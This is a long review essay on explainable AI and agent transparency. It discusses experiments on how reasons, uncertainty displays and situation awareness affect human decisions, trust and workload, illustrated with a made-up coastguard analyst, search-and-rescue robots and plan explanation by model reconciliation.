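The results so far are mixed. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a hypothesis-driven system based on weight of evidence with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People using the hypothesis-driven system made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they rejected slightly more good advice than people who received recommendations.

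*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions. The system tested showed its evidence only on request, and people made little use of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory would predict this, because asking for evidence, reading it and weighing it takes more work than accepting a recommendation.

A more recent experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), measured more than accuracy. Participants judged whether a theme was present in a text and picked out the words that supported it. The researchers assigned them to one of five conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with the chance to explore alternatives, or evidence with no recommendation. After exclusions, 290 participants remained.

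The main measures came from signal detection theory. **Sensitivity** (d′) is how well a person tells cases where something is present from cases where it is absent. The **criterion** (c) is how readily the person says that it is present. Two people can have the same accuracy and sensitivity but very different criteria, as with these two analysts who each judge 50 threatening and 50 harmless ships:

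| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Threats recognised | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False alarms | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.38 | +0.38 |

The first analyst misses five threats and the second misses 15. If one type of display made people perform like the first analyst and another made them perform like the second, a comparison of accuracy would show no difference, but the difference in missed threats would matter a great deal to the coastguard when choosing which display to buy.

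Even supporters of evaluative AI don't recommend it for everything. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It proposes evaluative AI for experts who face serious consequences and have time to explore the options. The analyst with six hours for one ship fits that description, but she wouldn't if she had half an hour for four ships.

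### Informing the person instead of explaining the adviser

In a 2022 talk, Srivastava and Feigh proposed leaving the AI unexplained and instead showing people the state of the world on which it bases its suggestion, so that they can form their own judgement. They argued that organisations often can't replace the black boxes they already use, that researchers don't agree on what makes a good explanation, and that an explanation that helps one user may not help another. In the terms used earlier, the system would share situation awareness without tracing its reasoning.

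*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, tested the idea on 90 people recruited online. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory. All of them saw six charts describing the trajectory, including its speed, heating and acceleration. They made an initial decision, learned whether the AI agreed, and then made a final one.

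One group received no information about conditions on and around Mars. Another saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third saw the same information and also had to answer questions about it. Separately, half the participants had to rate each trajectory chart as good, bad or uncertain.

People who saw the conditions made better initial decisions. Their decisions matched the AI's, which were always right, about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those who had not seen them. Rating the charts made no significant difference. Once people learned the AI's view, all groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, so the information did not significantly improve the final decisions.

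Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that the information reduced over-reliance, because people without it changed their minds more often to match the AI. The experiment can't establish this, because the AI never gave wrong advice and everyone who switched to its view was therefore correcting a mistake. People without the information also disagreed with the AI more often at first, so they had more decisions to change.

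The experiment shows that people judge a proposal better for themselves when they know the conditions it has to work in. Those who had this information reported more effort but less frustration. No group received an explanation of the AI's reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether situation awareness works better than explanation.

For the coastguard, this would mean showing the analyst the weather, the traffic around the ship and the positions of the patrol boats, and asking for her view before she sees the system's. That would help her notice that a boat had put to sea an hour ago, but she couldn't tell from this whether the system had taken the boat into account.

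### From online volunteers to working analysts

Most of these experiments used people recruited online for tasks that need little training. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, which suggests that such experiments may underestimate what professionals would gain. But this comparison is also across different experiments, and it measures the effect of AI assistance in general, not of explanations.

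Professionals may be better at checking advice because they know more. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. For example, an analyst who knows the boats and the harbour can check the claim that no boat can arrive in time more easily than someone recruited that morning.

But even in professional tasks, people can't always use an explanation to check the AI's recommendation. Fok and Weld's table includes Jesus and colleagues' study of fraud detection, the task closest to the analyst's, and Sivaraman and colleagues' study of sepsis treatment. Both studies used explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld judged that these explanations didn't let people verify the recommendation, and neither study found complementary performance.

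A trial with working analysts would need many cases, because the most important measure is how they respond to wrong advice, which good systems rarely give. Suppose the coastguard wanted to detect the fall in the opening example, from rejecting 60 per cent of wrong advice to rejecting 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the coastguard would need about 40 wrong recommendations with explanations and 40 without, even if every decision were independent. If 80 per cent of the advice were right, the trial would need about 400 decisions in all. The coastguard could use recordings of past ships, so that mistakes in the trial wouldn't put any cables at risk.

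## Planning missions with an advising agent: reasons and uncertainty added step by step

An agent can reason correctly and still recommend the wrong plan because it lacks information that its human partner has. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested whether people catch more of these mistakes when the agent shows its reasons and uncertainty. Participants acted as operators of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the operator decided what to do.

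The experiment supported IMPACT, a US Defense Department project to develop an agent that plans for several unmanned vehicles at once. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the participants were college students, and the agent was a simulation that researchers could quickly reconfigure to show more or less information. The vehicles had to defend a base. In a review of such experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) write that the agent compared plans by speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities.

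Each operator completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. An operator who always accepted the first choice would be right five times in eight. To do better, the operator had to notice when a plan conflicted with the outside information.

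### What each display added

The displays followed the three levels of the SAT model and combined text, a pie chart and changes to the vehicles on a map. The right-hand column gives an invented equivalent for the coastguard analyst.

| Display | What it showed | The analyst's version |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The basic plan | "First choice: aircraft. Second choice: patrol boat." |
| Levels 1 and 2 | The plan and the agent's reasoning | Adds: "The aircraft will reach the ship sooner." |
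| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | The plan, the reasoning and the projected outcome, including uncertainty | Adds: "It should find the ship within 50 minutes, but fog makes this uncertain." |

Suppose the duty officer has told the analyst that he wants someone to board the ship. The aircraft can't put anyone on board, so she should choose the boat. She could work this out from the first display, but the second makes it easier to see that the system ranked the plans by arrival time and ignored boarding.

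### More right advice accepted, more wrong advice rejected

The National Academies committee quotes these changes from Mercado and colleagues' paper:

| Information added | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | +11% | +12% |
| Projections and uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Mercado and colleagues concluded that adding reasons led people to accept more of the agent's correct recommendations but adding uncertainty did not, so they did not treat the 2 per cent increase as a real gain. Both additions helped people reject wrong recommendations.

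If the figures are percentage points, they are easy to convert into missions. Each block had five right recommendations and three wrong ones, so adding reasons led to this many more correct decisions per block:

0.11 × 5 + 0.12 × 3 = 0.91

Adding projections and uncertainty led to a further gain of 0.52 per eight missions. Most of this gain came from people catching the agent's mistakes, so it depends on how often the agent makes them. If the agent were wrong in only one mission in ten and people responded at the same rates, this gain would fall to about 0.26, while the gain from reasons would hardly change, at 0.89. Those rates might change too, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

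These results are better than those for the beer reviews and law-school questions, where explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. A likely reason is that Mercado and colleagues' participants had their own information to compare with the agent's reasoning. The experiment did not test mistakes such as miscalculating how long a vehicle's fuel would last, where an explanation based on the wrong figure could have looked sound.

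### Trust rose without a measured cost

According to the paper's abstract, participants rated the agent as more trustworthy and easier to use as the displays' level of transparency increased. However, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports that trust increased only when the display included uncertainty.

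People therefore trusted the agent more while rejecting more of its bad advice. Chen and colleagues think people can come to trust an agent to recognize its own limits if it tells them when it is uncertain. The analyst might trust a system more after it had warned her about fog a few times and the fog had delayed the aircraft.

The additional information did not slow responses or increase workload, whether workload was measured objectively or by participants' ratings. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people who identified targets with an automated classifier did so more accurately when they could see the classifier's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

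The reasons may have saved participants some thinking, or participants may have skipped part of the display.

### What the steps cannot separate

Every display with projections and uncertainty also included reasons, so the experiment measured what projections and uncertainty add to reasons, but not what they would do alone. To see why this matters, suppose people rejected 50 per cent of wrong recommendations with the basic plan. The starting figure is invented, but the increases are the reported ones:

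| | No projections or uncertainty | Projections and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasons** | 50% | Not tested |
| **Reasons** | 62% | 76% |

The missing figure, for projections and uncertainty shown without reasons, would be 64 per cent if the two kinds of information helped independently, 76 per cent if projections and uncertainty made the reasons redundant, and 50 per cent if they were useless without the reasons. The reported results fit all three possibilities. A designer with a small screen would want to know which was true, because redundant reasons could be left out.

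The Shapley calculation for the ship classifier avoided this problem by averaging over every order in which the facts could be added. Mercado and colleagues tested only one order. Completely separating the effects of reasons, projections and uncertainty would take eight displays, one for each combination. At eight missions per display, each person would have to complete 64 missions.

The comparison between the first two displays is more informative about reasons, because the second display adds reasons without projections. Adding reasons to a display that had only the plan improved people's decisions, but the comparison doesn't show whether the same amount of other useful information, such as the vehicles' arrival times, would have helped as much.

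Because the agent was simulated, the experiment also leaves out the hardest part of explaining, tracing what a working system did. The researchers could make sure that the displayed reasons suited the plan, but a real planner might display an unfaithful reason, as in the case of the idle aircraft. The figures of 11 and 12 per cent are best read as an estimate of how much suitable reasons help once a system has them.

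### Separating uncertainty from projection

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with three slightly different displays. The first showed the plan and reasons, the second added projections and the third added uncertainty. The researchers also moved most of the additional information below the map, where it appeared as text and a sliding scale.

Chen and colleagues report that people again performed best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise. But this time people took significantly longer to respond as the displays showed more information. The new layout may have made them look back and forth between the map and the text, or they may have read more of the text.

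This experiment is more informative about uncertainty because only one of the three displays included it. All three gave reasons, so the experiment can't measure the value of reasons. Even together, the two experiments don't show how people would perform if they were given uncertainty without reasons.

The reports on trust are less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that when people saw more information, they trusted the agent's ability to analyse it more, while the National Academies committee lists Stowers and colleagues among those who found that adding information about uncertainty did not improve trust. Both claims could be true if trust rose when projections appeared and then levelled off, or if the researchers measured several kinds of trust.

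People may also dislike a display that helps them. According to Bhaskara, participants in Stowers and colleagues' research gave the interface lower usability scores when it included uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, also reports that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance and use of its most important parts rose. A coastguard that chose a display based on analysts' preferences might reject the one that helped them most.

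### A reason that helped and a detail that hurt

Wright and colleagues came closer to testing reasons by themselves in two experiments with RoboLeader, the agent that recommends new routes for a convoy. Participants had several other tasks to do at the same time, which the researchers designed to produce a high workload. RoboLeader's messages took one of three forms:

- a recommendation to change route
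- the recommendation and a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead"
- the recommendation, the reason and the time since the information arrived, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"

In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not the new one. Those who received a brief reason for the recommendation chose better routes and were less likely to accept recommendations complacently than those who received only the recommendation. Their reported workload was no higher.

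Adding the time removed the benefit, and people were about as complacent as those who received no reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the time was ambiguous. "1 hour" could mean that the fog report was an hour old and the fog might have lifted, or that the convoy would reach the fog in an hour. The two readings call for different decisions, and the participants had little time to work out which was right.

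Participants in this experiment reported less trust with the message that helped their decisions than with the two that led to worse ones. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, trust and good decisions had risen together. Designers therefore can't use a rise in trust to judge whether a display is working.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped in general. The reasons appeared to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. Participants may have needed the reasons less because they could compare the routes themselves.

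A reason is therefore most useful to the analyst when it adds information missing from the rest of her screen. If the chart already shows that every patrol boat is in harbour and eight hours from the ship, repeating this in the system's explanation helps her little.

### When there is no advice to accept

The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker in experiments where people only watch an agent. Selkowitz and colleagues tested a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and chooses its own route. Participants looked out for threats in the surroundings while keeping track of the robot through its display. Each person used four displays, in an order that varied between people:

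1. The robot's goal, location and resources, and its view of the squad and surroundings.
2. The same information with the robot's main "motivator", such as saving time.
3. All of this with its predictions, including how much of its resources it would use and when it would arrive.
4. All of this with uncertainty, drawn as coloured auras around symbols.

The researchers tested participants with questions at Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Participants understood the robot's reasons better when the display added predictions than when it gave the reasons without them. A motive such as "save time" may make more sense to someone who can also see that the robot is predicted to arrive late. Predictions also helped participants anticipate what the robot would do.

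Adding uncertainty did not further improve situation awareness. Trust was highest with the third display and slightly lower with the fourth, but the difference was not significant. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that trust did not rise further when the interface added uncertainty, but Selkowitz co-wrote that paper, so it may not be independent confirmation.

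In an earlier experiment, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), people used displays with three amounts of information to supervise a robot as it crossed simulated cities. More information helped them trust the robot appropriately but did not improve their situation awareness.

These results may differ from Mercado and colleagues' because the participants had a different job. Someone choosing between two plans can use uncertainty to decide whether to reject the first, but someone watching a robot act on its own has no recommendation to reject. Fog on the aircraft's route matters to the analyst while she is choosing between an aircraft and a boat, but much less once the aircraft has taken off and she can only follow its progress.

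### How to show uncertainty

Even when uncertainty bears on a decision, its effect depends on how the system presents it. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, cited by the National Academies committee, the way an AI system showed its confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide. Selcon found that decisions took longer when a system gave high confidence levels for its recommendations, possibly because high figures for several options make it harder to choose between them. For example, "aircraft 92 per cent, boat 90 per cent" leaves the analyst with more to think about than "aircraft 92 per cent, boat 40 per cent".

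Kunze and colleagues found that people who could see a system's uncertainty took over from it more successfully and trusted it more, but also had a higher workload. The committee concludes that researchers still need to work out how best to calculate and present a system's confidence.

RoboLeader's "1 hour" suggests that a display should also state what the uncertainty affects. If the analyst sees only "last radar contact 40 minutes ago", she has to work out how far the ship may have moved. The system could instead tell her, "The ship could be up to 4 nautical miles from this position", if it assumes that the ship has travelled at no more than 6 knots since then.

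### The same experiments in three reviews

Reviewers generally find that transparency helps, but they draw on overlapping sets of experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The National Academies committee cites Wickens and colleagues, who reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. These occur when people who have left a task to automation are slow to notice a failure or take over.

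Bhaskara reviewed five studies and drew more cautious conclusions. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes reduced it. Response times and reported workload seemed unaffected, while the results for trust and usability were inconsistent. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, even though the SAT model is named for it.

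Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021 and kept 17 of the 1,714 articles they found. They grouped the experiments by what the person had to do:

| The person's job | Studies | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three studies and no effect in one; no change in workload |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance and awareness, often with less workload |
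| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern, and little measurement of performance |

The coastguard analyst belongs in the first row, where the evidence is most favourable. Even there, response times were longer in one experiment, shorter in two and unchanged in another.

Van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't calculate an average effect because statistics were missing, so the table doesn't show how large the benefits were. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used students or other people without expertise in the task. All 17 also added information cumulatively, so combining them can't separate the effect of reasons from that of the other information any better than Mercado and colleagues' experiment could.

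In one experiment, a small robot sent messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision, which most people would have guessed from the original message, did not improve situation awareness or performance. It also increased workload, probably because people had more text to read.

Workload ratings may also miss some of the effort. One group of researchers used eye-tracking and found that each look at the squad robot's display lasted longer when the display contained more symbols. The analyst might not feel busier with a fuller display but could still spend less time looking at the other ships.

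### Operators who knew the job

The review's most useful experiments for judging professional work are three by Skraaning and Jamieson, who recruited licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled. Operators reported less workload, detected more problems and responded to them faster.

The second experiment also tested spoken messages. Operators reported better situation awareness when the messages included both what had failed and why. In the first experiment, feedback without the reason had made no difference to reported awareness. These results may not show that giving reasons improves awareness, because the operators rated their own, and van de Merwe and colleagues caution that such ratings may measure confidence instead.

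In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant during a start-up, and separate displays showed its past and present activities. The displays did not improve awareness or workload. Operators who had them were worse at detecting when the plant departed from its normal state, and checked system information less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators had trouble watching the plant and the agent at once.

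The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so either change could explain the poor result. Still, the coastguard has good reason to try putting the system's explanation beside the ship on the chart before giving the analyst another screen to watch.

### Explanations for spacecraft crews

Some recent experiments vary the type of explanation in simulated spaceflight, where a crew may have to act on an agent's advice without waiting for help from Earth. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) examines how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a simulator where conditions change as people work. Measuring all five can reveal when people like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions,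 as happened with the beer reviews.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* is about people who diagnose spacecraft faults with an AI adviser. Each session included cases with a fairly certain diagnosis and cases without one. People performed significantly worse on the uncertain cases, but the more advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance there.

In this experiment, the fault that people had to diagnose was uncertain, whereas Mercado and colleagues varied whether people could see the agent's uncertainty about its plan. The result suggests that the analyst's system could explain clear cases briefly and give fuller explanations when the evidence about a ship conflicts. However, like Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, these would not warn her of mistakes the system made with high confidence.

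## Search-and-rescue robots: saying what, saying why and correcting the human's picture

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, researchers supplied the reasons that a simulated agent displayed. An agent that plans towards goals can produce such reasons itself, because it stores the goal for which it chose each action. Researchers often test this ability in simulated search and rescue. The robot and its human partner work in different parts of a damaged building, so each sees things the other can't, and they waste time if both search the same room.

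### Tracing an action to a goal

Many goal-driven agents follow the **belief-desire-intention (BDI)** model, which takes its terms from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do. In an agent's program, beliefs are stored information about the world, desires or goals are the states the program is set to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has adopted. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, finds plans that suit its beliefs and goals, selects one and carries out the next action.

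Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, built such an agent for a computer game in which it and a person deliver coloured blocks in a set order. The players can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in, so they have to exchange messages. Two of the agent's rules determine its next job:

- If it is free and knows of a block that it can pick up for the sequence, it adopts the goal of delivering that block.
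- If it is free, knows of no such block, and nobody has checked or is checking the next room, it adopts the goal of checking that room.

When the agent sets off, it can add the goal to its message: "I am going to Room C2 to deliver a light green block." The explanation is faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's, because the agent is going to the room to achieve the goal it states. It is also useful, because a partner who heard only the destination wouldn't know whether the agent was going to search the room or fetch something, and might go looking for the same green block.

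The message leaves out the beliefs that led to the goal. For example, when the agent goes to check a room, its partner doesn't learn that the agent knows of no block to deliver. The agent's program also stores that belief, so a longer explanation could include it.

Sixteen people played the game once with explanations and once without. Their average times were almost the same, at 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without. On a seven-point scale, they rated how good an idea they had of what the agent was doing at 6.1 with explanations and 5.1 without, a significant difference. Their ratings of how well they understood its reasons barely differed, at 5.9 with explanations and 5.7 without.

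The agent had added a reason, but people mainly felt better informed about what it was doing. This makes sense because "to deliver a light green block" also describes the agent's current job. Harbers and colleagues suggest that in such a simple game, people could usually guess the agent's reasons from its actions, and that reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as it saved.

### A robot with four ways of communicating

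*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) separated the two kinds of message more thoroughly. Its 72 participants each worked with a virtual robot, RescueBot, to find eight injured victims among 28 people and animals spread over nine areas. They had ten minutes to bring the victims to a drop zone in the right order.

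Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot:

- **Silent.** It only asked for help when it needed it.
- **Transparent.** It disclosed what it was doing, what it had found and what it suggested.
- **Explainable.** It disclosed the same things and added reasons.
- **Adaptive.** It gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

The table shows some of the messages, with invented victims and areas filled in:

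| The transparent robot's message | What the explainable robot added |
|---|---|
| "Moving to area 3" | "to pick up the elderly man" |
| "Girl not present in area 5" | "because I searched the whole area without finding girl" |
| "You should pick up the woman in area 2" | "because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults" |
| "I suggest you pick up the dog in area 7" | "because area 7 is far away and you can move faster" |

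Every participant did the task twice, once with low interdependence and once with high. In the low condition, the person and the robot each had four victims and a drop zone of their own. In the high condition, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone. The robot also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it needed the person's help.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the task twice and asked eight questions about the robot, such as which areas it had searched and where it was. Participants rated their trust and workload in questionnaires. The researchers measured reliance as the percentage of victims whom the participant found first but the robot rescued.

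### What changed when the robot gave reasons

The trust and reliance figures below are relative effects, the chance that a score from a given group is higher than one picked at random from all the scores, with ties counting as half. A figure of 0.50 means that the group's scores tend to be neither higher nor lower than the scores overall.

| | Silent | Transparent | Adaptive | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
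| Trust | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Reliance | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Workload out of 100, low interdependence | 39 | 35 | 34 | 30 |
| Workload out of 100, high interdependence | 45 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| Awareness questions right, low interdependence | 18% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Awareness questions right, high interdependence | 56% | 59% | 69% | 71% |

People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better, but giving reasons had no measurable further effect on either. Communication style had an effect size of 0.81 on trust and 0.38 on reliance.

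Verhagen and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance. People relied more on the explainable and adaptive robots than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one. But reliance on the explainable robot did not differ significantly from reliance on the transparent one, so the evidence that reasons add to reliance comes mainly from the adaptive robot, which gave fewer reasons than the explainable one.

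This kind of reliance also differs from accepting advice. The experiment measured how willing people were to leave a victim they had found for the robot to pick up. It could not test whether people relied on the robot when they shouldn't have, because the robot never misidentified or dropped a victim. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that it helped when the robot explained why it was travelling. Someone who reads that the robot is going to pick up the elderly man can look for the next victim.

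The researchers found no evidence that the robot's reasons increased its partners' workload. Partners of the silent robot reported the highest average workload, although the differences between the four groups were not significant. With only 18 people per group, the study could have missed a small increase.

Interdependence had larger effects than communication style on several measures. When interdependence was high, people trusted the robot less, relied on it much less (an effect size of 1.20) and reported more workload. Teams also performed worse. Communication style had no significant effect on team performance, which combined time left, victims rescued and victims delivered in the right order.

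The robot's reasons may still have affected how the partners shared the work. People rescued a larger share of the victims under high interdependence when their robot was silent or transparent, but not significantly more when it gave reasons. They also sent more messages under high interdependence, but only when the robot communicated with them.

### Reasons that improve awareness

Under low interdependence, people with any of the communicating robots answered more situation-awareness questions correctly than those with the silent one. Under high interdependence, only the explainable robot's partners did significantly better, scoring 71 per cent against 56. Communication style accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in scores under low interdependence and 16 per cent under high.

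The explainable robot's partners scored 12 percentage points higher than the transparent robot's, but this difference was not significant, so the result doesn't show that explaining was better than disclosing. The adaptive robot's partners scored almost as well as the explainable robot's. Their result narrowly missed significance, but their robot may still have helped.

The explainable robot's reasons could have improved awareness by including facts that the questions tested. None of the questions was about why the robot had done something. Under high interdependence, two of the eight were about which victims it couldn't carry and which it couldn't identify, and the explainable robot's reasons contained the answers. Two questions are worth 25 percentage points, so they could account for the whole 15-point gap. The averages combine all eight questions, so they can't show whether this happened.

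Those two questions also replaced others from the low-interdependence test. The silent robot's partners improved from 18 per cent on that test to 56 per cent at high interdependence. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a robot they depend on, but easier questions may explain some of the improvement.

The two functions can therefore be strictly separated in a robot's messages, but not in the effects of those messages. The researchers could build a robot that disclosed information without explaining it, but they couldn't give people a reason without also giving them further facts, some of which a test of situation awareness would cover. For example, a robot that says "I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults" explains a request, describes one of its lasting limits and tells the person which victims to collect.

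These facts are more useful when teammates depend on each other. Each extra percentage point on the awareness test was associated with 0.27 more points in team performance under high interdependence, compared with 0.10 under low interdependence. The association may not be causal, because people who were good at the task may have scored well on both measures.

### Moral decisions in a burning building

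In the 2026 dissertation, Verhagen turns to decisions that a robot arguably shouldn't make alone. A firefighting robot makes routine choices itself but passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator. If it mistakes a sensitive situation for a routine one, the operator has to notice and take the decision back. To help the robot recognise sensitive situations, Verhagen worked with the Rotterdam fire department on a questionnaire in which people rate how sensitive a situation is and say which features matter most, such as the number of victims or how long the fire has burned.

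Researchers then have to decide whether the operator is really in control. Verhagen adapts a method that scores links in a chain, including how involved the operator is, how well they understand and can interact with the robot, and whether they understand their moral responsibility. The weakest link largely determines the final score. In one example, an overloaded operator who understands everything but cannot intervene scores 0. An inexperienced operator scores 2 because of weaknesses in all three abilities. The overloaded operator may need fewer messages from the robot, while the inexperienced one needs training.

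In research published separately as *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), Verhagen found that people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on greater moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences of a decision. Such an explanation is also a projection, the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

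Operators may not read explanations when they need them most. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts made little use of an agent's explanations during a simulated task, possibly because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent, although they later said the explanations were useful. The experts also felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences of the team's decisions appeared much later. An explanation of the consequences might reduce this effect if operators read it.

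The dissertation also describes TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), a working system for a firefighting robot. Firefighters usually steer such robots by remote control using a camera, which is difficult in smoke. TEAMS proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. Verhagen evaluated it with people who used it in person, and showed videos of it to non-experts and domain experts. He presents TEAMS as a way to deal with poor visibility, but concludes that users need training and that the system needs further refinement and better-optimised software.

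### The fewest facts that make a plan look right

RescueBot attached reasons to its messages whether or not its partner needed them. Another approach bases the explanation on what the partner believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside whose map predates the disaster. If the robot takes a route that looks needlessly long on the old map, the commander will wonder why. In **model reconciliation**, the robot explains its plan by correcting the commander's model, and an algorithm looks for the smallest correction that makes the plan optimal in the corrected model.

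Suppose there are four routes to a victim, with these costs in minutes:

| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor B | 3 | Blocked |
| Corridor C | 5 | 5 |
| Corridor D | 6 | Blocked |
| Gap in a collapsed wall | No such route | 9 |

The robot takes corridor C, which scores 5 on a scale where lower is better. The commander expects it to take corridor B, which scores 3. Their maps differ in three places, but the robot needs to report only that corridor B is blocked. With that correction, the best remaining route on the commander's map scores 5, so the robot's choice makes sense. The robot doesn't need to mention that corridor D is also blocked, because D wouldn't have been the better route.

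Formally, let π be the robot's plan, H the human's model and R the robot's model. An explanation E is a set of changes that bring H closer to R, and H + E is the human's model after those changes. The explanation is complete if:

cost(π, H + E) = cost\*(H + E)

Here, cost\* is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in that model. A **minimally complete explanation** is the smallest E for which this holds. In the example, the two sides are 5 and 3 before the explanation and both 5 after it. If corridor D had cost 4 on the commander's map, the robot would have needed to report both blockages.

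Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two simpler kinds of explanation. A model patch reports every difference, here three facts, two of them irrelevant to the plan. A plan patch reports only differences that affect the actions in the plan. Both maps show corridor C as open, so the plan patch would be empty. The commander would know the route was possible but still think corridor B was quicker.

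"Corridor B is blocked", like RoboLeader's "Dense fog ahead", could also appear in a routine status report as situation awareness. It becomes an explanation because the robot chose it by comparing its plan with the alternatives the commander had in mind, so it answers the contrastive question "Why not corridor B?" To choose this fact, the robot has to work out what its plan depends on, even though the message doesn't state this. The analyst's system could explain its recommendation in the same way. If she expected it to recommend a patrol boat, it might only need to tell her that the nearest boat is under repair.

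The method shows only that the robot's plan is optimal given certain facts, not how the robot found it. It therefore works with any planning program that finds optimal plans, but it could also justify a plan chosen for another reason. If a programmer had told the robot always to use corridor C, the same calculation would produce the same explanation, and the commander would wrongly expect the robot to use corridor B once someone had cleared it.

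The robot also needs a model of what the commander believes. This is easy to build if both started with the same map, but harder if the commander has heard about some of the damage by radio. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed the robot already had this model, and left the problem of learning it to other research.

A small correction can also undo an earlier one. Suppose the robot later explains a different journey by reporting that a stairwell has opened. If the stairwell seems to offer a four-minute route to the first victim, the commander may doubt the earlier choice of corridor C, unaware that rubble blocks the far end of the stairwell route. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a stricter kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains later, but they did not test it.

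### Whether people explain and understand this way

Chakraborti and colleagues first asked people to take the robot's role. Participants saw a plan, their own map and a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans, and 22 people provided usable data.

The 12 people without further instructions mostly marked every difference. The other 10 were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. This shows that people can find minimally complete explanations, but not that they prefer them, since the only group that usually gave them had been told to be brief.

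More participants agreed that map changes were necessary than agreed that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some comparing the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. Others left out facts that a teammate could infer from what had already happened. For example, if the robot has just driven through a corridor that the commander thought was blocked, it may not need to report that the corridor is open.

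In a second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on their own map and had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up five points to get an explanation, or skip the map without penalty. The robot gave a minimally complete explanation, a model patch or a plan patch, chosen at random.

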